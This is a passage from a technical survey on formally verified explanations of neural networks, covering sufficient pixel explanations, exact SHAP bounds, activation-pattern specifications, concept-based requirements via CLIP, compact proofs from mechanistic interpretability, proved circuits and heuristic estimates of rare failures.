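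FaVeX instead labels such a pixel "unknown" and lets it vary in later queries. The larger region makes counterexamples easier to find:

| Network | ReLUs | Images, ε | Pixels in the explanation | Of these, with a counterexample | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 20 | MNIST, 0.1 | 71 | – | 21 s |
| Fully connected | 100 | MNIST, 0.2 | 83 | – | 48 s |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 24,600 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 462 | 210 | 19 min |
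| Convolutional, 7 layers | 230,000 | MNIST, 0.25 | 457 | 207 | 74 min |
| Convolutional, 7 layers | 230,000 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 733 | 467 | 109 min |

The rows for the largest network average results over only three images. Researchers had also trained both convolutional networks for provable robustness, which makes the queries easier.

A counterexample here may depend on the unknown pixels changing too, so a pixel that has one may turn out to be unnecessary once the unknown pixels are fixed. De Palma and colleagues illustrate their definition with a tumour classifier that has nine inputs. Under the usual method, the verifier proved that the eighth input could vary freely. Under the new one, it found a counterexample for the same input, because the seventh, on which it had timed out, was now free as well. Fixing all the pixels in the explanation still guarantees the answer.

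### Explaining one particular mistake

Misreading a stop sign as "no passing" is bad, but misreading it as a speed limit of 60 could be fatal. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) therefore let the user specify which wrong class matters. Their tool, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly each affects that class's score. It then finds the longest run from the top of the ranking for which it can prove that changing all these pixels by up to ε never makes the specified class overtake the correct one. Adding pixels can only make this condition harder to satisfy, so a binary search finds the longest run in about ten queries.

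| Network | ViTaX: pixels, time | VeriX: pixels, time |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 121, 12 s | 472, 700 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 31, 47 s | 765, 1,536 s |

These numbers describe different things. VeriX proves that the network's answer holds if the pixels it selects stay fixed, while ViTaX proves that changing the pixels it selects cannot make the network switch to one named class. To check whether the ViTaX pixels also support the answer when fixed, Wang and colleagues replaced all other pixels with those from images of the named class. On the traffic signs, the network switched to that class in 30% of trials with the ViTaX pixels fixed, compared with 7% with the VeriX pixels fixed.

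They also present a small set as a sign of a good explanation, which is questionable. The method searches for the largest set that can change without causing the error, so a fragile network produces a small set and a very robust one produces a large set. An average of 31 pixels may show that the explanations are focused, or that changing a few more pixels might be enough to make the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

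### Networks that are easier to explain

Explanations become much cheaper if features can't interact. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up the results:

f(x) = β + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn),

where β is a constant. It answers "yes" if the sum is at least 0. The two-input network does not have this form, because the effect of x2 depends on whether x1 is larger.

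In such a model, the most that each feature can lower the sum does not depend on the other features. Suppose the sum is 9.5, and five features can lower it by 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9. Freeing them in this order works for the first three, which together can lower the sum by 7. Freeing the fourth would raise that total to 13, which is more than 9.5, so the last two features stay fixed. No smaller set of fixed features is sufficient. Starting with the feature that can lower the sum by 9 would have left the other four fixed.

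Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use a verifier to bound each feature's effect just precisely enough to sort the features. A binary search then finds how many can be left free, so the number of queries about the whole model grows logarithmically with the number of features. On a breast cancer dataset, the explanations contained 4.0 features on average and took 36 seconds, compared with 16.3 features and 637 seconds for the one-at-a-time method. On a credit dataset, they were about the same size (3.8 features for both methods) but took 133 seconds instead of 408. On a second credit dataset, they were smaller (5.6 features instead of 9.5) but took 318 seconds instead of 250.

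People usually interpret these models by plotting each small network's output at many sample points. To test this, the researchers replaced every verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The explanations were smaller and took less than seven seconds, but a verifier confirmed only 31% and 25% of them on the two credit datasets. Even when a curve has only one input, samples can miss a narrow dip, just as the test points in the second section missed the spike between them. These explanations take little compute, but they require a restricted model. For example, no additive model can represent a rule that approves a loan only if the applicant has both savings and a guarantor, or both a job and a house.

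### SHAP values with proven bounds

Boetius and colleagues take another approach and use verification to compute an attribution exactly. For n features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n! ]·( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ).

S runs over all subsets of the other features, and v(S) is the average output when the features in S take their actual values and the rest come from background data. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, and computing the sum exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP-complete problem.

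Their algorithm, VeriSHAP, applies branch and bound to subsets of features. For the input (0.9, 0.2) with baseline (0, 0), adding x2 raises the output by 0.2 if x1 is not in the subset and by 0 if it is. Before any split, bound propagation shows only that the increase is between 0 and 0.2, so the SHAP value of x2 must also be in that range. Splitting on whether x1 is in the subset gives both increases exactly, and their average, 0.1, is the SHAP value. On a larger network, a group of millions of subsets may need no further splitting if the bounds show that the feature has the same effect in all of them.

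This happened with a convolutional MNIST network. Boetius and colleagues divided the image into 64 squares, which gives 2^64 subsets, and VeriSHAP computed all 64 values exactly in 34 seconds. It was less successful on tabular data, where v averages over 100 background examples. It found exact values for networks with up to 25 features, taking a median of 316 seconds with 25. For a network with 60 features, it took 13 seconds to find each value to within 10% of the output. On three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, it found no tight bounds. The existing exact method, which evaluates every subset, was faster up to about 20 features and ran out of memory beyond that.

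Statistical estimators are still much faster for a single rough answer, and the exact values are useful for measuring the estimators' errors. But exactness doesn't help with the bank's risk model, because the scores of 0 for A and 0.5 for B were already exact.

### Objections to sufficient explanations

When the algorithm frees a feature, the feature may take values that no real input has. Freed pixels can form random noise, and an applicant aged 20 can have 40 years of work experience. The guarantee still holds for real inputs, because the proof covers them too. However, the explanation may include a feature only because of a counterexample that could not be a real input.

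For example, suppose x1 and x2 never differ by more than 0.2 in practice. At the input (0.7, 0.8), fixing x2 = 0.8 then guarantees that x1 is at least 0.6 and the answer is "high". Over the whole square, x2 is not sufficient because x1 could be 0, so the algorithm reports x1 as the only explanation and misses x2. Adding the constraint to the query solves the problem here, but nobody can write down such constraints for photographs. Attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME have a similar problem, since they also run the network on artificial combinations of values.

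Explanations can also be too large to read. An explanation of an MNIST image can include 457 of its 784 pixels, and De Palma and colleagues call one of their own standard explanations too large to be meaningful. They respond by highlighting the pixels with counterexamples, but there are still 207 of those.

*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) instead looks for features that, when fixed, preserve the answer with at least a chosen probability while the others vary at random. At (0.4, 0.9), the two-input network answers "high", and guaranteeing that answer requires fixing both features. If only x2 is fixed and x1 is uniformly random, the answer stays the same with probability 90%, because only values of x1 up to 0.1 change it. This explanation is half as long, but it no longer guarantees the answer, and the probability depends on the assumed distribution. *Delivering Inflated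 Explanations* (2023) keeps the guarantee and makes the explanation more informative by widening each fixed value to a set of values, so "x1 = 0.9" could become "x1 is above 0.5".

The size of an explanation also depends partly on the verifier. Each timeout adds a pixel that a better verifier might have freed, so a large explanation doesn't necessarily mean that the network relies on many pixels.

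Another problem is that the explanation depends on the choice of ε. If the network is locally robust at the chosen ε, no feature has to stay fixed and the minimal explanation is empty. At (0.9, 0.2), the explanation is empty for every ε below 0.4 and is x1 from 0.4 upwards. An explanation within an ε-region therefore describes what could change the answer nearby, which may differ from what the answer is based on.

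Pictures of such explanations are easy to misread. For one traffic sign, Bassan and colleagues found that the sign's red circle was not part of the explanation and said it did not seem very important. But ε was 0.01, so the proof covered only changes of up to 1% of the range of each colour value in the circle. The circle stayed red throughout, so the network may still depend on it completely.

Using the whole domain as the region avoids this. The statement that x1 = 0.9 forces "high" then holds for every possible x2, so it explains the answer for every input with x1 = 0.9, not just (0.9, 0.2). For an image classifier, however, the verifier would have to let every freed pixel range from black to white. This would make its bounds far looser, and many more pixels would probably have to stay fixed.

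## How explanations could help verification

In the two-input network, the explanation "x1 = 0.9" for the answer at (0.9, 0.2) generalises to the rule "if x1 exceeds 0.5, the answer is high". This rule covers half of the square and four fifths of the "high" region, while the neighbourhood of (0.9, 0.2) with ε = 0.1 covers 4% of the square. A second rule, "if x1 + x2 exceeds 1, the answer is high", covers the remaining fifth of the "high" region.

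An explanation can become a specification for a large region. Researchers have also proposed using explanations to write requirements in human terms, diagnose counterexamples, guide the verifier's search and shorten proofs.

### Rules from activation patterns

Trained networks have no formula to read such rules from. In DeepSafe, Gopinath and colleagues had looked for large regions by grouping inputs that lie close together. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) instead groups inputs that the network processes in the same way. Its rules are activation patterns, which list some ReLU units that must be active and others that must be inactive.

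If we fix the state of every unit, the network is linear, so we can derive a correct rule from a single input without search. At (0.9, 0.2), both hidden units are active and the output is 2·x1, which gives the rule "if x1 > x2 and 2·x1 > 1, the answer is high". The unnecessary condition x1 > x2 limits this rule to 37.5% of the square, less than the rule above covers. In a large network, a rule that fixes every unit's state may cover hardly any input besides the one it came from.

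One of their methods therefore drops conditions, first on whole layers, starting with the last, and then on single units. After each removal, it uses Reluplex to check whether the remaining conditions still guarantee the answer. The algorithm for finding sufficient explanations works the same way, but on input features instead of units.

The other method needs fewer queries. For many known inputs, it records which units in one layer are active, then trains a decision tree to predict the network's answer from these records. Each branch of the tree is a candidate rule. If Reluplex refutes a candidate, the method adds to the rule every unit that was in the same state for all the known inputs that satisfy it, and tries again.

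On an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, the decision trees produced 25 candidate rules in under five minutes. One of them, for "clear of conflict", covered 109,417 of the 384,221 known inputs. Within five minutes, Reluplex proved a stricter version of this rule, which fixes 48 of the 50 units in the fifth layer.

A condition on 48 units in the fifth layer means little to an engineer. Gopinath and colleagues also derived rules about the network's five inputs, but this approach needs a separate rule for each way the earlier layers can behave. They proved 3,600 of these rules, which together covered only 5,532 known inputs, or about 1.5 each. A few findings were still informative. For an intruder 48,608 feet directly behind and with a certain relative heading, the network's output is "clear of conflict" whatever the two speeds are. Experts on the system confirmed that this was valid and new to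 them.

### One pattern for a whole class

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, looked for a single pattern that describes a whole class. They ran the training images of a class through the network and kept the units that were in the same state for at least a chosen share of those images. A lower share admits more units, which makes the pattern stricter.

In an MNIST network with 1,024 ReLUs, the pattern for the digit 1 with a share of 100% covered 1,124 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, but the network classifies some inputs that follow this pattern differently. With a share of 99%, the pattern covered 959 of the test images (84%), and the verifier Marabou proved that the network classifies every input in the domain that follows it as a 1. The neighbourhoods of the training images covered none of the test images.

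The results on CIFAR-10 were weaker. Geng and colleagues took seven images with known counterexamples nearby and checked whether a nearby input that follows the pattern could still be misclassified as one particular class. With ε = 0.12 and a share of 90%, they proved that no such input exists for three of the seven images. The known counterexamples near those three don't follow the pattern.

Two years later, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, removed units that the proof did not need. For the digit 0, the pattern shrank from 751 units to 480, and its coverage of the test images rose from 71.5% to 98.8%. This took 751 calls to the verifier. A variant that drops random groups of units took 33 calls and reached 93.0% coverage.

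They also estimate that the region for the digit 0 became about 10^8 times as large, but in 784 dimensions, widening each side of a box by only 2.4% increases its volume by the same factor.

For ACAS Xu, they measured how much of the "weak left" region each kind of specification covers in one type of encounter:

| Specification | Share of the region covered |
|---|---|
| Neighbourhoods of three inputs | 4.2% |
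| One pattern shared by the same three inputs | 10.6% |
| One pattern learned from the whole region | 26.4% |
| The same pattern without unnecessary units | 32.4% |

So a pattern can cover nearly eight times as much as the neighbourhoods, but two thirds of the region still has no guarantee. Verifiers cannot yet check patterns for larger networks. For VGG-19, an image classifier with 8,192 units in its fully connected layers alone, Geng and colleagues could only estimate the patterns. The estimated patterns rejected all the adversarial images in their tests, but the attacks aimed only to change the network's answer. An attacker who knew the patterns could also try to satisfy them.

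The most serious objection is that the patterns come from the network itself. In the two-input network, the rule "if y exceeds 1, the answer is high" covers the entire "high" region but is worthless, because it only repeats the network's own decision rule. Patterns in the last layers come close to this, as Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge, so high coverage alone doesn't make a pattern useful. In 2022, Geng and colleagues showed a test image labeled 7 that follows a proved pattern for the digit 1. They attribute this to a doubtful label, since the image also looks like a 1 to people. But a clear 7 that the network misclassifies as a 1 could also follow the pattern, and the proof would then guarantee the wrong answer.

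Proving a pattern also guarantees nothing about inputs just outside it. The input (0.52, 0.2) satisfies the rule "x1 exceeds 0.5", but if x1 falls by 0.05, the answer changes to "low". The confidence-based definitions of global robustness rule out such changes for inputs that the network classifies with high confidence.

### Requirements in human concepts

An engineer might want to require that a network recognise trucks by their wheels, which is hard to express in terms of pixels or activation patterns. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) presents a specification language for such requirements. Its basic statement compares how strongly two concepts are present in the same image, for instance "wheels are more strongly present than ears". A developer can require this to hold whenever the network answers "truck".

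They use CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, to measure how strongly a concept is present in an image. CLIP converts images and texts into vectors, and training makes the vector of an image point in a similar direction to the vector of its caption. The vector for "wheels" is the average of the vectors of several captions that mention wheels. The strength of the concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between the concept's vector and the image's vector.

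Analysing CLIP together with the classifier would make the query far too large. Mangal and colleagues avoid this by fitting a matrix and a constant vector that convert the classifier's internal representation of an image into approximately the vector that CLIP would produce. The verifier can then skip CLIP's image network and the classifier layers that turn pixels into the internal representation.

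Suppose the converted representation consists of two numbers, a for wheels and b for ears, and the classifier outputs "truck" when a + 0.5 > b. The requirement is that a > b whenever the classifier outputs "truck". It fails at a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, where the classifier outputs "truck" although the number for ears is larger. Finding this counterexample only requires solving two linear inequalities. However, there may be no image that produces these two numbers, in which case the counterexample is a false alarm.

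They demonstrated the method on a ResNet that distinguishes ten classes of ImageNet photographs. Whether such a proof holds for real wheels depends on how accurate the conversion and CLIP are. The conversion minimises the average error on training images, so it can be wrong for other images.

CLIP is also an unreliable detector. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares CLIP's average scores for images of the same class with and without a given concept. In 40 to 50% of cases, the images without the concept scored higher, which is little better than guessing. Comparing wheels with ears is easier because the two concepts usually belong to different kinds of object, but this also makes the requirement less informative. If CLIP gives a high "wheels" score to anything that looks like a truck, a network can satisfy the requirement without using the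 wheels.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) builds sufficient and contrastive explanations from concepts of this kind. CLIP has a known flaw: it places images and texts in separate parts of the vector space, which makes them harder to compare. The paper corrects for this by subtracting the average image vector from every image vector and the average concept vector from every concept vector. This correction doesn't ensure that the score for "wheels" depends on wheels in the image.

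### Diagnosing counterexamples

When a verifier finds a counterexample, developers want to know what caused it. *Model checking deep neural networks* suggests using LIME to identify the input features behind a violation and layer-wise relevance propagation to identify the units behind it. Comparing the relevance scores of different inputs might show what distinguishes a violation from normal behaviour. The survey presents this as a promising direction, not as a tested method.

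LIME's scores call for some caution because they can be correct for small changes to an input and still miss the effect of a larger one. For the two-input network, the first section gave (0.45, 0.2) as a counterexample to robustness around (0.55, 0.2), because its output is only 0.9. Near this point the output is 2·x1, so LIME gives x1 a score of 2 and x2 a score of 0. A developer might conclude that only changing x1 can correct the answer. But raising x2 to 0.6 also corrects it, since the output is then 1.05.

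In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues tried a different kind of diagnosis. They took an image of a 1 that their MNIST network misclassified as a 2, extracted its activation pattern, and computed a box of images inside the corresponding region. The network is guaranteed to make the same mistake on every image in the box, so developers can draw as many examples of the error as they like to look for a common cause or retrain the network.

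### Choosing where to split

Lin and Hong's verifier for recurrent networks already uses SHAP, an explanation method, to choose case splits. But the gains they report are over not splitting at all, so they don't show whether SHAP chooses splits better than another rule would.

Which units to split matters, since SABRE, the verifier for pairs of runs, solved far more problems with carefully chosen splits than with random ones. But SABRE chooses splits by how much each would tighten the bound, which may be a better guide than how much a unit contributed to the answer.

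In the two-input network, for example, h1 contributes 1.1 to the output at (0.9, 0.2) and h2 contributes 0.7. An attribution would rank h1 first, but h1 is never inactive on the square, so splitting it gains nothing, and all the error comes from h2. A verifier would skip a stable unit like h1 anyway, but an attribution can also rank two unstable units in the wrong order for splitting.

Explanations can also determine which queries to verify, as the pixel ranking in ViTaX does. The guarantee Wang and colleagues give holds even if the ranking is poor, though it then applies to less relevant pixels.

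### Shorter proofs from intermediate rules

An activation pattern can also be an intermediate step in a proof. To prove that every input in a region gets a certain answer, a verifier can first prove that every input in the region follows the pattern, and then that every input following the pattern gets that answer. The first proof involves only the layers up to the pattern. The second doesn't depend on the region, so developers can reuse it for other regions.

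Gopinath and colleagues tried this on three ACAS Xu properties. For the first, the two queries took seven minutes together, while Reluplex needed 31 minutes to prove the property directly. For the other two, no single pattern covered the whole region, so they divided it into many pieces and checked these in parallel. The longest check took 90 minutes for one property, which takes about five hours to prove directly, and 130 minutes for the other, on which Reluplex had timed out after 12 hours. These two comparisons are less clear because part of the gain comes from dividing the region and using more processors.

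### Proofs from understanding the mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) went much further with a network small enough to understand almost completely. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned. Their network was a transformer with a single attention head that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. They trained 151 versions with different random seeds, and on average these gave the right answer for 99.92% of sequences.

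All the versions work in much the same way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. For the sequence 10, 9, 9, 9, 10 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53% of the attention, so it narrowly outweighs the three 9s. For 10, 7, 7, 7, 10 gets 93%. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. A proof that uses the mechanism need only consider sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Bounds for these also cover the sequences that mix several smaller numbers. This leaves at most 64³ combinations, about 262,000. Simplifying the network's weight matrices reduces the work further, but each simplification adds an error that the proof has to allow for.

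| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| With further shortcuts | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| With the same shortcuts but cruder bounds | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The advantage grows with the length of the sequence. With ten numbers, the first proof would have to run about 10^18 sequences, while the number of combinations in the second would stay the same.

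The last two rows need the same amount of computation, so a short proof isn't necessarily weak. Gross and colleagues found that proofs that use a more accurate account of the mechanism tend to give tighter bounds, though they call this evidence suggestive. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) reverses the idea and treats compact proofs as a test of an explanation, because a good explanation should lead to a short proof with a tight bound.

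Unlike a local robustness proof, these proofs account for every input in the domain, but they guarantee only average accuracy. The 95.3% bound allows errors on up to 4.7% of sequences, although the network is wrong on about 0.08%.

The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is noise, meaning small effects of the weights that follow no pattern anyone can describe. A proof must allow for all these effects combining in the worst possible way. Suppose 100 of them each shift a score up or down by 0.1. If the directions are unrelated, the total shift is typically about 1, but a proof must allow for 10. In the experiments, one path through the network had almost no effect on the network's real accuracy. Yet one of the short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of 63% with a careful bound on the noise in this path, and only 0.0003% with a cruder bound.

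### Circuits with a guarantee

Gross and colleagues worked out the mechanism by hand. Other researchers search automatically for a circuit, a subset of a network's parts that produces nearly the same output as the whole network when the rest are switched off or fixed at constant values. They usually compare the circuit with the network on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead require the two outputs to differ by at most δ on every input in a neighbourhood.

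To check this, they place the circuit beside the full network, give both the same input and use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs. This resembles self-composition, except that the second copy has parts missing and the input is shared. The search starts with the full network and removes one part at a time as long as the proof succeeds.

They compared this with a version of the same search that tests only samples. The parts are single units for MNIST and image filters for the other networks. TaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images.

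| Network | Parts in the circuit: sampled / proved | Sampled circuits that hold in the whole neighbourhood | Time: sampled / proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 s / 50 min |
| MNIST | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 s / 10 min |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 s / 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s / 3 min |

Most of the sampled circuits therefore differ from the network somewhere in the neighbourhood. Circuits with a few more parts matched the network everywhere in it, but took thousands of times as long to find.

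Removing one part at a time doesn't always produce a small circuit, because parts can cancel each other. Suppose three units contribute x2, x1 and −x1, so their sum is x2. Removing either the second or the third unit alone changes the sum, so the search keeps both, but removing both together leaves the sum unchanged. Sufficient explanations don't have this problem, and Hadad and colleagues proved that circuits don't have it either under a stricter requirement. The circuit must match the network whatever values the missing parts could take, and these values must be able to occur in any combination.

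A proved circuit could in principle make later proofs easier. If every score of the circuit is within δ of the network's, and a verifier shows that the circuit's top class always leads by more than 2δ, the network gives the same answer throughout the neighbourhood. But proving that the scores match already requires a query that contains the whole network, so using the circuit can save work only if developers want to verify several properties over the same neighbourhood. The method is also limited to networks that α,β-CROWN can handle, and the networks in the experiments come from the usual verification benchmarks.

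### Estimates where proofs are out of reach

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, has proposed giving up certainty to avoid the problem of worst-case noise. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu described the idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). A heuristic explanation treats two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection, and then corrects the estimate. Number theorists reason similarly when they estimate how many twin primes there are, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many.

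For example, suppose we want the average of h1·x1 in the two-input network for uniformly random inputs. The average of h1 is 1 and the average of x1 is 0.5, so multiplying them gives a first estimate of 0.5. But h1 is x1 + x2, so it tends to be large when x1 is large. Accounting for this adds the variance of x1, which is 1/12, and gives the exact answer, 7/12.

The case for heuristic estimates is strongest for rare failures. Suppose a network fails only when two particular units are active together, and each is active for one input in 1,000. A proof that considers the units separately can only show that at most one input in 1,000 fails. If the units are unrelated, a sample of 10,000 inputs will probably contain no failure, but it can't confirm a rate as low as one in a million. Multiplying the two rates gives a heuristic estimate of one in a million, which improves if someone discovers how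 the units are connected.

However, the estimate is not a bound. If training has linked the two units, the true failure rate could be 1,000 times as high, and an attacker could search for inputs that activate both. The result also depends on which connections people look for. A developer who reports only those that lower the estimate can make a dangerous network look safe. The 2022 paper leaves open whether any general procedure can accept good arguments of this kind without also accepting misleading ones.

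Early experiments had mixed results. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways to estimate how often small transformers produce a very unlikely token. Extrapolating from the network's internal values worked better than plain sampling. But searching for inputs likely to produce the token, which requires no explanation of the network, worked better than both.

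### Whether the help is circular

Guaranteeing an explanation requires a verifier, so explanations with guarantees seem unable to help with networks that verifiers can't handle. An explanation without a guarantee may be false, so it seems a poor basis for a proof.

This worry is partly justified. Nobody could check the patterns for VGG-19, and certifying a circuit takes a query about the whole network. But explanations can still help find a proof, which a verifier then checks. The decision trees in the ACAS Xu experiments guaranteed nothing, yet they suggested a pattern that split a 31-minute proof into two queries that took seven minutes in total.

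A misleading explanation can waste all the available time, but it can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim. If a pattern doesn't guarantee the network's answer, the verifier fails to prove that it does. If SHAP selects a useless unit, the verifier splits it and gets no closer to a proof.

This protection doesn't extend to explanations that define the claim. Suppose a verifier proves that "wheels" outweigh "ears" whenever a network classifies an image as a truck, but CLIP's vector for "wheels" responds to vehicles of any kind. The proof is correct, but the developer still draws a false conclusion from it. No improvement to the verifier would reveal the mistake, because it comes from labelling that vector "wheels".
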